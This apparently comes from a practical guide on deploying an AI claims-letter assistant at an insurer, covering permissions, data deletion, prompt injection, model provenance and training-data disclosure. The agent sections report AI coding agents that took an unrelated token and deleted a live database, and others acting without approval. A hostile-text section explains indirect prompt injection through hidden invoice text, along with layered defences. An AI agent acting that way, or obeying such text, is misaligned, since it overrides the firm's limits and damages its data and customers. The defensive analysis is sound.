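1. Give every shared folder an owner, because someone has to decide who needs it.
2. Have the owners remove access that people don't need, starting with folders open to the whole firm.
3. Delete or archive stale files, subject to the legal periods for keeping records.
4. Put sensitivity labels on what remains.

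Fixing permissions comes before deleting stale files because closing a folder takes minutes, while owners can argue for months about which files to keep. Deleting first would, however, leave fewer permissions to fix. Stale files also cause wrong answers, because a 2019 policy may match a question as well as the current one. Labels come last because labelling files that will soon be deleted wastes effort, and because a label protects a file only if every product respects it.

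Firms can set a rule that stops Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat from processing emails with a confidential label, but this protection failed in early 2026. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers reported on 21 January that Copilot was using such emails. On 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders in a service notice. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* quotes Microsoft confirming that Copilot Chat had summarised labelled messages.

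Faulty software caused this failure, not an open folder. The bug affected people's own sent mail and drafts, which they had mostly written themselves, so it probably revealed few secrets to colleagues. But for at least two weeks, AI processed emails that the firms had decided it shouldn't. Even when the software works as designed, labels can cover less than a firm expects. CX Today's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* quotes Microsoft documentation saying that a label may exclude a file from Copilot in certain Office apps but leave it available in Teams and Copilot Chat. A label failure matters much less if the salary spreadsheet is in a folder that only human resources can open.

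### Deleting one note about Mr Hale

Suppose Mr Hale learns that a note in his claim file mentions an argument with his neighbour in 2019, and he asks the insurer to delete it. The GDPR lets the insurer keep records it needs for legal claims, such as the surveyor's report, but the insurer has no good reason to keep the note. It normally has a month to respond. Deleting the original takes a minute, but the assistant may have made several copies.

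| Copy | How to delete it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Index entries | Delete the chunks and their numbers | Finding every chunk that came from the note |
| Cached answers | Delete answers that drew on the note | The cache must record its sources |
| Conversation history | Delete the exchanges that quote it | Several handlers may have them |
| Saved memory | Delete the fact and any summary of it | A remembered fact may not show where it came from |
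| Logs and backups | Let them expire, and repeat the deletion after restoring a backup | A court may have ordered the firm to keep them |
| Fine-tuned model | Retrain it without the note, or stop using it | No dependable way to remove one fact |

Deleting a person's data from the index is fairly easy if the insurer has planned for it. The DSK notes that a firm can find and delete individual entries, as in any database. But Darapaneni and colleagues say that most systems keep no list of which chunks concern which person. A search for "Hale" would miss a chunk that says only "the policyholder shouted at next door's builder". If each chunk carries the number of the document it came from, the insurer can delete all of a document's chunks without relying on names. It should also check that deleting a file deletes its chunks, because some indexing software may only add new files.

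Some assistants store facts from one conversation for use in later ones, and this saved memory is harder to trace to its source. A stored sentence such as "Mr Hale is difficult" doesn't show which note it came from. Under the memory policy that Darapaneni and colleagues wrote for their Indian insurer, every fact must be stored with its source, and the assistant may not store its own inferences about people. Facts expire 180 days after their last use, so one that comes up every few months would never expire. A letter assistant hardly needs memory between claims, so the insurer can turn it off.

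Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a firm's own documents, for example to teach it the house style. Information from those documents becomes part of the model's parameters, where there is no separate entry to delete. "Machine unlearning" aims to remove the influence of particular training data, but Darapaneni and colleagues describe it as a research result that firms can't yet rely on. The DSK also regards deletion inside language models as largely unsolved. An output filter can stop the model from mentioning the argument, but the information may still be in the parameters. The insurer could fine-tune the original model again without the note, but it would have to do this after every successful deletion request.

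Fine-tuning also combines files with different access permissions in one model. Bhatt and colleagues propose that a firm give a fine-tuned model only to people who are allowed to open every document it was trained on. The firm must then choose between training on more documents and serving more users. Suppose 50 handlers are allowed to read 500 property files, but only ten of them are also allowed to read 100 injury files. A model trained on the property files can serve all 50, while one trained on all 600 files can serve only ten. Bhatt and colleagues choose between models by multiplying documents by users, which gives 25,000 for the property model and 6,000 for the other.

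With many overlapping permissions, finding the best combination is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The paper's shortcut starts from each distinct list of permitted readers, finds all the documents those readers share, and adds anyone else who may open them all. Microsoft, where the researchers work, sells a version of this as Copilot Tuning, so it has an interest in fine-tuning, but the rule itself follows from ordinary access control. The rule is very strict for the insurer, because if each handler can open only her own claims, no claim file is readable by all of them. The insurer could still train on public policy wordings and blank template letters, which would teach the model the style without revealing anything about Mr Hale.

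### When the software can act

The assistant described so far only reads documents and writes drafts. If it can also send the letter, change the claim record or order a payment, it is an agent, and its mistakes take effect before anyone has seen them. Darapaneni and colleagues describe "excessive agency" as the gap between what a system is meant to do and what its permissions let it do. They say it usually arises because programmers grant broad permissions for convenience while building the prototype and never withdraw them.

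An accident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, shows how wide that gap can be. In late April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, gave a routine task to Cursor, an AI coding tool running Anthropic's Claude. According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses*, the agent was working in a test environment when a credential didn't match. Without asking, it took an access token from an unrelated file and used it to delete, in nine seconds, the storage volume that held the company's live database.

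The hosting company, Railway, published its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Nobody had told the agent to delete anything. The token gave access to the customer's entire account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab concedes that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used the programming interface, where deletions took effect immediately.

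SecureWorld says the backups were on the same volume and disappeared with it. Abdelwahab says they only appeared unavailable, and that Railway also keeps copies at another site. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) confirms that Railway recovered the data. Railway has also extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface.

Railway has an obvious reason to emphasise the agent's behaviour, but a careless script with the same token could have done the same damage. The agent did, however, go looking for the token, whereas an ordinary script with the wrong credential would have stopped with an error message.

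Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about what caused a similar incident. The newspaper reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had chosen to delete and re-create an environment in December 2025, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. The interruption lasted 13 hours, and the newspaper relied on four unnamed sources (TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*). Amazon blames a misconfigured role and says that any tool, or a person, could have caused it. Both accounts may be true, since an agent can take a harmful action that tighter permissions would have blocked. A firm can fix an agent's permissions more easily than its behavior. Amazon now requires a colleague's review before anyone gets access to live systems.

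### Limits for an agent

An agent needs its own account. If it uses a handler's login, the insurer can't tell from its records which of them changed a claim, and it can't block the agent without blocking the handler too. But an account that can open every claim would recreate the access problem in the index. The software should therefore allow an action only if both the agent and the handler it is working for have permission for it.

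The agent's account should have only the rights its task requires, a principle known as least privilege. Its access tokens should be narrow and expire quickly, and nobody should leave other tokens in files the agent can read. PocketOS might have kept its database if the stray token had covered only the test environment.

Limits on an agent's spending and actions cap the damage from mistakes that its permissions allow. Suppose an agent may pay claims of up to €200 without approval. If it makes one wrong €200 payment a minute from Friday evening to Sunday evening, it pays out €576,000 in 48 hours. A daily cap of €2,000 on total payments would reduce that to between €4,000 and €6,000, depending on when the cap resets. A cap on the cost of running the model is also useful, because an agent stuck in a loop can keep sending requests until it uses up the budget.

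Before an AI agent takes a step the firm can't reverse, such as sending a letter, paying money or permanently deleting a file, a person should approve it. The approver needs to see the letter itself, or the payment's amount and recipient, and the agent needs approval again if it changes anything afterwards. For steps the firm can reverse, a delay or an undo button is often enough and doesn't wear out the approver with constant requests.

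Recovering files that an AI agent deletes depends on working backups. In October 2026, an agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a Swedish television series, and the backup system failed too, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The broadcaster blamed "the human factor". The report relies on a newspaper's unnamed sources.

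Human approval can also fail. *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) reports that in March 2026 an engineer at Meta followed faulty advice from an internal AI agent and exposed sensitive company and user data to employees who shouldn't have had access. The exposure lasted about two hours. OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) adds that the agent had acted without approval, but in Knowles's account a person took the step that exposed the data. A second person who checked the change without relying on the agent's explanation might have caught the error.

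### Hostile text in a document

An insurer's files contain many documents written by outsiders, some of whom have a financial interest in a claim. In an attack called indirect prompt injection, a claimant could add a line to a repair invoice, perhaps in white letters on a white page, instructing any AI that reads it to describe the damage as covered. This can work because the language model receives the handler's request, the insurer's instructions and the invoice as one continuous text, and it can't reliably separate instructions from material it should only read.

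Access rights don't stop an invoice from misdirecting the model, because the invoice belongs in the file and the handler is allowed to open it. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes the same point about documents with a low classification, which get little scrutiny but can still misdirect a model. The firm therefore has to limit what can happen after the model reads the text, as well as check who is asking.

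Darapaneni and colleagues calculate how several layers of defence might combine, using assumed rather than measured figures. They suppose that hostile text in a document gets past the model's own training 80% of the time. Adding a filter on the user's request lowers the rate only to 76%, because the hostile text isn't in the request. Adding a filter on the output lowers it to 42%. The largest improvement comes from a two-model design they credit to Simon Willison. One model reads the outside documents, can't take any action, and passes only a structured summary to the other, which can act but never sees the documents. This lowers the calculated rate to 4.2%.

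Multiplying the failure rates is correct only if the layers fail independently, and two filters built on the same model might both miss the same attack. The filters in this example also block 4.9% of legitimate requests, or about two a day for a handler with forty letters. Even with two models, a false statement from the invoice could still end up in the summary. The same line of white text could cause a payment if the assistant can pay claims, but only a bad draft if all it can do is write drafts.

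### What the insurer's assistant may do

The insurer can now set the letter assistant's permissions for the pilot.

| Item | Permission | How the insurer enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| The claim open on the handler's screen | Read documents fit to quote to the customer | Temporary access to that claim number, after a live check that it is in her queue |
| Other claims | None | The temporary access doesn't cover them |
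| Policy wordings | Read current versions | A separate index that contains no customer data |
| Medical reports and fraud investigations | None | They aren't in any index that the assistant can search |
| Staff records | None | Its account has no rights in the human resources system or its folders |
| Drafts | Save to the open claim, up to 60 a day for each handler | It can add a draft but can't change the decision or delete anything |
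| Sending letters | None | It has no connection to email or the post room |
| Payments | None | It has no connection to the payment system |
| Memory between claims | None | Switched off |

None of these limits depends on an instruction in the prompt. If the insurer told the assistant never to send a letter, it would usually comply, but malicious instructions in an invoice could override that. The assistant can't send anything because it has no connection to the email system. The handler reads the draft, corrects it and sends it from the claims system under her own name.

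Because the assistant reads only one claim at a time, a handler can't ask it how the insurer treated similar kitchen floors last year, which would help her treat Mr Hale consistently. Giving the assistant access to all past claims would let her ask, but it would also let any handler search every customer's history. The claims department could instead write up twenty or thirty typical decisions without customers' details and add them to the index of policy wordings.

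## Finding out what a model is and what it was trained on

The insurer's contract and permissions limit what can happen to Mr Hale's claim notes, but the insurer can't learn from them which model writes his letter. A vendor can sell an assistant under its own brand without mentioning that another company trained the model. Even if the insurer knows the model's name, it may learn very little about the text used to train the model.

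### Facts that change a decision

The insurer should look for eight facts before it approves a model. The base model in the first row is the existing model that a company tuned for its own purposes.

| Fact | Decision it serves |
|---|---|
| Developer and base model | Whether a fault or lawsuit reported elsewhere affects the assistant |
| Exact version | Whether earlier test results still apply |
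| Architecture in outline, such as size and types of input | Whether the insurer could run it in-house, and whether it can read a surveyor's photographs |
| Sources of training data | How much copyright protection to ask for, and whether the model is likely to write the insurer's language well |
| Training cut-off | Which recent rules the insurer must supply in the prompt |
| Later tuning | Whether the developer's published tests still describe this model |
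| Tests | What the insurer still has to test itself |
| Known limits | Which uses to prohibit in the register |

The training cut-off is the date after which the developer added no more data. Suppose the national regulator shortened the deadline for complaints in September 2026. A model whose data end in February would probably give Mr Hale the old deadline, unless the insurer puts the new one in the assistant's standing instructions.

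A fact about a model helps the insurer make a decision only if it could change what the insurer does, and much of what developers disclose could not. The insurer would treat a model the same way whether it was trained on 12 trillion or 15 trillion tokens of text, but it would rerun its test letters if the vendor had switched versions last week. Some facts that don't affect the insurer's decision matter to other people. A newspaper publisher wants to know which websites a developer copied, and the insurer's sustainability team may want to know how much electricity the training used.

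### System cards and datasheets

A system card is a developer's published report on a model's training, tests, limits and safeguards. It is the best place to look for tests and known limits, but it usually describes the training data in a few sentences. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the card for the Claude 4 models, which describes their training data as a proprietary mix of public information from the internet up to March 2025, non-public data from other companies, work by paid contractors, conversations from users who had opted in, and data Anthropic generated itself. This gives the insurer a cut-off date but doesn't identify any specific books or websites.

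Test scores are much less useful if the test questions were in the model's training data. In the first version of its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic wrote that the only questions it had used in training from ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles, were the public training questions. It later corrected this in the changelog, because the training had also included public test questions. The published scores were still valid because they came from a separate set that the model hadn't seen. The insurer should read the changelog and keep a dated copy of the card.

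A datasheet describes one dataset, including who collected it, where the data came from, how the collectors cleaned it and which uses they advise against. Developers of large closed models rarely publish one covering all their training data. The insurer is more likely to get one for the small dataset that a vendor used for tuning, and that one may matter more. If the vendor tuned its model on 10,000 real claims letters, the insurer should ask which companies supplied them, whether those companies had permission to share them, and whether customers' names are still in them, because the model could put one of those names in Mr Hale's letter.

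### What EU law requires

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build the model into their own products, as WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* explains. The developer must also publish a summary of the training content. Developers that release a model's parameters under a free and open licence must still publish this summary, but they are generally exempt from the other two requirements unless the model is powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk".

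The insurer has no right to the second document because it only uses the assistant. Its vendor has that right if it builds the assistant on another company's model. The insurer can therefore require the vendor in the contract to pass on the model's known limits and any restrictions on its use.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format of the summary. Developers tick a size band for each type of data, list the large public datasets they used, and report whether they used customers' conversations or AI-generated text. For websites they crawled themselves, they must name the crawler and list the top 10% of domain names by volume of content, with a shorter list for small companies. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this information will help copyright holders judge whether a developer has respected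 the conditions for lawful text and data mining. The Commission did not design the summary mainly for business buyers, such as an insurer choosing a letter assistant.

The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. By early December 2026, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from a research group in Dublin, had found 80 summaries and listed 46 other models that seemed to need one. Those 46 include several of the smaller, cheaper models that the insurer might well choose for letters, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. The list is preliminary, and the group may have missed some summaries because developers often put them on pages that are hard to find.

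The tracker grades each summary for transparency and usefulness, using the method set out in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). Pleias, a small French developer, and the Swiss AI Initiative get mostly As. The best-known commercial models get Cs for transparency and mostly Ds for usefulness. The EU's AI Office is investigating whether developers have complied, and those that haven't risk fines.

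### One summary in detail

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is dated 23 July 2026, the day the model went on sale in the EU. Anthropic selected the largest size band for both text (more than 10 trillion tokens) and images (more than a billion). It used no video or audio. It names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and mentions specialised datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face. It also reports using licensed data, other private datasets, AI-generated data and "acquired physical texts".

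The answers become vaguer where the template requires more detail. For domain names, Anthropic lists kinds of website, such as technical documentation, document-sharing sites and maths sites, and says they include addresses ending in .com, .org and .net, which would describe most of the web. It describes its private datasets as covering "diverse domains and content types". In the field for the AI models that generated synthetic data, Anthropic lists types of model, such as large language models, and says elsewhere that some of the data came from its own unreleased models.

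Other developers' summaries have similar gaps. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found in August that no developer had named the websites it crawled, and that most named Common Crawl without giving the version. Each version covers a different period, so readers can't tell which pages the developer copied.

A few lines are of some use to the insurer. Anthropic writes that it may train on chats and coding sessions if users send feedback or otherwise allow it, subject to its contracts. A handler who clicks the thumbs-down button under a bad draft may be sending Mr Hale's details for training, so the insurer should either check whether its business terms rule this out or turn the button off. Anthropic also marks "model dependencies" as not applicable, which suggests that Opus 5 isn't a modified version of another model. The training cut-off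 is less helpful, because Anthropic collected "some data" up to July 2026 but the model may have very little information about that summer.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is clearer on one point, since OpenAI states that GPT-5.5 is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model. OpenAI also states that the summary covers later releases in the same series, and names GPT-5.4 as one source of synthetic data. But the summary also lists websites by category, and OpenAI ticks the same top bands for text and images. In *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, Maynard points out that these bands often group very different models together. A model trained on 11 trillion tokens would fall in the same band as one trained on 100 trillion.

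### California's law

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), it requires developers of generative AI publicly available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets that covers twelve topics. These include the datasets' sources or owners, the rough number of data points, the collection dates, and whether the data include copyrighted works, personal information or synthetic data. Developers must post the summary on their websites, so the insurer can read it in Europe.

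The law has produced less detail than the EU's template. PYMNTS compared the disclosures of Anthropic and another developer and found that neither named a specific dataset or source. Anthropic did name Common Crawl in its EU summary, so a form with a box for each answer seems to get slightly more detail from developers than a list of topics does. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, argues that Anthropic's document looks as if Claude wrote it and that developers aren't taking the law seriously. Even if Claude did write the document, it could still be accurate.

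Elon Musk's xAI sued to block California's AI training data law, AB 2013, in December 2025. A federal judge refused to suspend it on 4 March 2026, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). The judge found only that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win, and didn't decide whether the law was constitutional, as Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* explains. xAI appealed. In July, CAIDP expected the appeals court's opinion later in the year (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, 2026).

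### The transparency index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison of developers. It scores thirteen companies on their flagship models using 100 yes-or-no indicators, of which 34 cover the resources that go into a model, 30 the model itself and 36 its distribution and use. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers gathered the information on the other six, including Anthropic. Each company could then respond to its scores.

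The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, how people use the models, and the effects of that use. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so Anthropic's correction about the puzzles was unusual mainly because it was public.

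The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. In 2025 the researchers changed many of the indicators and added companies that disclose little, such as xAI and DeepSeek, so the fall in the average that year doesn't prove that companies became that much more secretive. But scores also fell at most of the companies they had assessed before. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025, though it still came third.

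According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, companies that sell mainly to businesses scored about five times as many points on average as the rest for transparency about the resources behind their models. This may be because business customers ask for the information, which is mildly encouraging for the insurer. A good score doesn't replace the document about a particular model, which may be missing. IBM and Writer, the two highest scorers, both have models on AIAL's list of missing EU summaries.

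### Why developers withhold the details

Developers resist disclosing their training data mainly because of competition. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI, in challenging the state's disclosure law, argued that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". A developer may have spent years finding good sources and filtering out bad ones, and a rival could copy that work from a detailed list. CAIDP, which supports the law, objects that xAI is claiming trade-secret protection for personal data and copyrighted works that it took from other people. California's attorney general argues that the law requires factual information that helps people choose between models, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The appeal may depend on how strictly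 US courts review laws that compel companies to speak, and Lawfare expects the answer to affect other AI transparency laws.

xAI's argument is much better for the recipe than for the ingredients. The proportions of each source, the order of training and the filters could all help a rival. The fact that a developer used Common Crawl would not, because so many of them do. IBM also disclosed far more than its competitors and still sells its models.

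Security is another possible reason for not disclosing training sources. If attackers knew which small websites a developer collects, they could plant text there to influence its next model. This is a fair objection to publishing a complete list, but a weaker one to naming the largest sources, which attackers can already guess.

Developers also have reason to fear lawsuits, because copyright holders could use a precise list of training data to decide whom to sue. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one authors' copyright case for $1.5 billion. AIAL found that the EU summaries it read in August mentioned none of the data sources involved in current lawsuits over AI training. Copyright holders would reply that this is why they need the list. The insurer can't settle that dispute, but a developer that withholds the list for fear of claims should at least be willing to protect its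 customers against them.

### Products built on an unnamed model

Sometimes a developer's disclosures don't help because buyers don't know whose model they're using. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This became public only after an independent developer identified the base model, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

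Anyone can download an open-weight model, tune it and publish the result under a new name, and others can then tune that version. Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in *Two Loops*. It can also be unclear how a single developer's models are related. In August, AIAL found a training-data summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and couldn't tell whether one model was the base of the other.

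Not knowing a vendor's base model matters most when something goes wrong with that model. Suppose researchers discover that a certain model obeys instructions hidden in invoices far more often than others. An insurer that doesn't know its assistant uses that model will keep using it, when it could have switched it off the same day. The vendor may have innocent reasons for not advertising its base model, such as changing models often or not wanting competitors to copy its choice, but neither justifies refusing to tell a customer in confidence. The insurer should ask which model the vendor started from and who trained it.

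### Tests of descent

Researchers can sometimes identify the base model that another model was built from using only that model's answers. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send the same random openings to two models and record the first token each one adds. They avoid openings such as "To be or not to", which nearly every model would continue the same way. They score similarity as the share of openings on which the two models agree. Since unrelated models also agree sometimes, they repeat the comparison with control models and report a match only if the suspected parent agrees significantly more often than any of the controls.

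If the vendor's model agrees with a suspected base model on 520 of 1,000 openings, and with the closest control on 310, that would be good evidence that the vendor's model descends from that base. A difference of 330 to 310 could easily be chance.

On more than 600 models from Hugging Face, a test for whether two models are related found 80–90% of the true matches, and 90–95% of the matches it reported were correct. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, which is small for a commercial product. Heavy tuning can hide a real relationship, and two unrelated models may look alike because their developers used similar data.

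Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, compare the meaning of models' answers instead of the exact words. They give the models multiple-choice questions and look for wrong answers that the source model gives consistently but other models rarely give. Sharing these mistakes suggests that a model was derived from the source. In one illustration with 40 randomly chosen questions, a tuned version of a Qwen model matched its parent on 32 answers and an unrelated model matched on 21. With 40 questions chosen by the new method, the counts were 39 and 10. Across 770 pairs of models, the test found 87.8% of the related pairs and wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated ones.

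As with the insurer's prompt filter, a low error rate can still produce many false alarms. If ten out of 1,000 products secretly use a certain model, the test will correctly flag about nine of them and wrongly flag about ten others. If the insurer does not suspect a particular model and compares one product with 50 possible base models, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%, assuming the errors are independent. A match is therefore a good reason to question the vendor, but not enough to accuse it.

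Both tests also assume that the vendor isn't trying to evade them. Zhang and colleagues need the source model's internal scores to choose their questions, so their method suits open-weight models best. The insurer may also be unable to run either test on the finished product. For example, a letter assistant that accepts only a claim number and one of six letter types can't take multiple-choice questions. The insurer would have to ask the vendor for direct access to the model, and a vendor that agreed would probably also name the model.

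### Chinese open-weight models

In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and China Select Committee (2026) published an investigation of US companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They found that these models are already widely used and hard to track, because a company can download one without paying or signing anything. Chinese models made up 41% of model downloads from the leading site over the previous year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

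The investigation covered Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, which is part of a larger system, could take six months, but that it could switch most other uses to different models almost immediately.

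The chairmen warn that companies may become dependent on Chinese models, as US phone networks did on Huawei's equipment. They also say that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to copy capabilities from American models, and that models may differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary tests miss. They cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that agents using DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents using American models. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to create a standard for tracing where models come from.

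The case for using the models is mostly practical. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* says DeepSeek's models appealed to users because they were free to adapt, cheap to run and good enough for many tasks, and that companies can use such models while keeping control of their data. In their July letter to DoorDash, the chairmen acknowledge the models' capabilities, lower cost and greater customisation (House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026)). They also accept that running a model on US servers substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China.

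The report is a political document with a classified annex, and three companies are too few to show how common the practice is. But it identifies a real problem for the insurer, which may be using a Chinese model through a vendor without knowing it. For a letter assistant that can't send letters or make payments, the finding about malicious instructions is a reason to test the model with a few doctored invoices, and the finding about code hardly matters. If the insurer later wants an agent that pays claims, it should give the evidence about malicious instructions much more weight. It should also run the same tests on an American or European model, because test results are better evidence than a developer's nationality.

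A more ordinary objection is that documents are missing. In August, AIAL found an EU training-data summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. By December, its tracker also listed summaries from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek, but none for Alibaba's Qwen or Moonshot's Kimi.

### When the training data stay unknown

The insurer will probably never learn everything that went into a commercial model. It can shift some of the risk to the vendor through a warranty, which is a promise that a fact is true. The insurer should ask for warranties that the vendor has named the base model correctly, has the right to supply it, and didn't tune it on other customers' confidential data. A vendor can usually make these promises because they concern its own conduct. It may refuse to promise that the developer obtained every training document lawfully, or promise it only "to the best of its knowledge".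 That wording gives the insurer little protection if the vendor never asked the developer.

Large AI vendors commonly offer their business customers a copyright indemnity, which is a promise to pay if someone else makes a copyright claim against the customer. If an insurer's AI assistant reproduced a page from a copyrighted book and the publisher sued the insurer, the vendor would defend the case and pay the damages, subject to exclusions.

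An indemnity's exclusions deserve more attention than the cover it promises. It often doesn't apply if the customer supplied the infringing material in the prompt, edited the output, switched off a filter, tuned the model, or should have known that the output was likely to infringe. Free accounts and trial features often have no cover. The exclusion for edited output is awkward for the insurer, because its handlers must correct every draft before they send it. The insurer should ask for wording that removes cover only if the edit caused the infringement.

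The insurer should also check whether the indemnity is capped. If the vendor limits its liability to a year's fees and the assistant costs $25,500 a year, the indemnity might not cover the legal fees. A free open-weight model usually comes with no indemnity, because the licence offers the model "as is". The insurer would also hold its own copy of the model, so a court ruling that the parameters contain copied works could affect it directly. An indemnity covers a claim for damages, but not the cost of replacing the assistant if a court takes the model off the market.

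How much this matters depends on the use. A letter about a leaking boiler is unlikely to copy anybody's book, because it consists mostly of Mr Hale's facts and the insurer's own policy wording. The marketing team's image generator carries more risk, because an advertisement might closely resemble an artist's work and thousands of people would see it. The insurer could accept a modest indemnity for the letters but insist on a much stronger one for the images.

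The insurer can run its own tests to answer questions that the documents leave open. It can ask the model about recent changes in insurance law to find out roughly where its knowledge ends, have it draft twenty letters in the national language, and give it the opening lines of a competitor's published policy to see whether it reproduces the rest. But testing the output can't show whether a developer had permission to train on a document.

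The insurer could refuse every model whose developer is vague about its training data, but that would leave only a few, such as those from Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. It should test at least one of these, because writing a polite letter may not require anything better. For most uses, though, unknown training data are a drawback to weigh against the benefits. The insurer should refuse any product whose vendor won't identify the base model and version, because it couldn't investigate a fault or explain to a regulator what it had bought.

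### Two candidates on one page

Suppose the insurer has narrowed its choice to Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5. Most of the page below comes from their EU summaries.

| Fact | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.5 | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the EU market since | 23 July 2026 | 23 April 2026 | Little; the insurer should ask both when they will retire the model |
| Base model | None listed | OpenAI states that there is none | None; both answers are acceptable |
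| Architecture | Not in the summary | Not in the summary | None, since the insurer won't run either in-house |
| Types of training data | Text and images | Text, images, audio and video | None; letters need text and perhaps photographs |
| Latest data | "Some data" up to July 2026 | Some data "no later than February 2026" | Little, if the prompt supplies current rules |
| Languages | European and non-European, with seven named as examples | Strong in English, with "substantial representation" of official EU languages | Test both in the national language |
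| Named public sources | Common Crawl, GitHub, Hugging Face | Common Crawl | None |
| Websites crawled | Categories only | Categories only | Ask both for a copyright indemnity |
| Use of customers' conversations | If users send feedback or allow it | From products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to settings and opt-outs | Confirm that the business contract rules it out |
| AIAL's grades for transparency and usefulness | C and D+ | C+ and D+ | None; the difference is too small |
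| Fifty old claims, drafts compared blind | To do | To do | Probably decisive |

Even the cut-offs differ less than they seem to. Read literally, OpenAI's sentence means only that some of the data date from February 2026 or earlier, which would be true of any model.

The summaries rule out an unpleasant surprise about the base model and show which questions to put in the contract. But they give the insurer almost no reason to prefer one model to the other, so it should choose on the quality of the drafts, the price and the data retention terms. If a third vendor offered its own-brand model at half the price but left the second row blank, the insurer should ask it to fill that row in before spending any time on the fifty claims.

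## Recording which model and which data produced a result

Suppose the insurer chooses Claude Opus 5, runs it in its own account on Amazon's cloud, and sends Mr Hale his letter on 14 April 2027. In December, he writes back. The letter gave clause 14 as the reason for not paying for his boiler, but he can't find that clause in his policy. The insurer now has to work out where clause 14 came from, and it can't do that from the letter alone.

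### The minimum record

A wrong clause could have got into the letter in several ways, and the insurer needs different evidence to check each one.

| Possible explanation | What the insurer needs on record |
|---|---|
| The model had changed, or another model answered | The model and version that produced the draft |
| Someone had edited the standing instructions | The version of the system instructions |
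| The handler gave the wrong reason | What she typed |
| The assistant read the wrong text | Each passage it retrieved, with the document's version |
| A tool returned wrong data or altered the claim | Each tool action and its result |
| The handler added the clause | The draft and her edits |
| The wrong person sent the letter | Who approved it, and when |

If clause 14 isn't in the instructions, the request, the retrieved passages or the tool results, and the handler didn't add it, the model almost certainly made it up. The insurer can only conclude this if the record is complete. A link to "current policy wording" isn't enough, because by December it may open a different document from the one the assistant read in April. The contract should also require the vendor to pass these details on.

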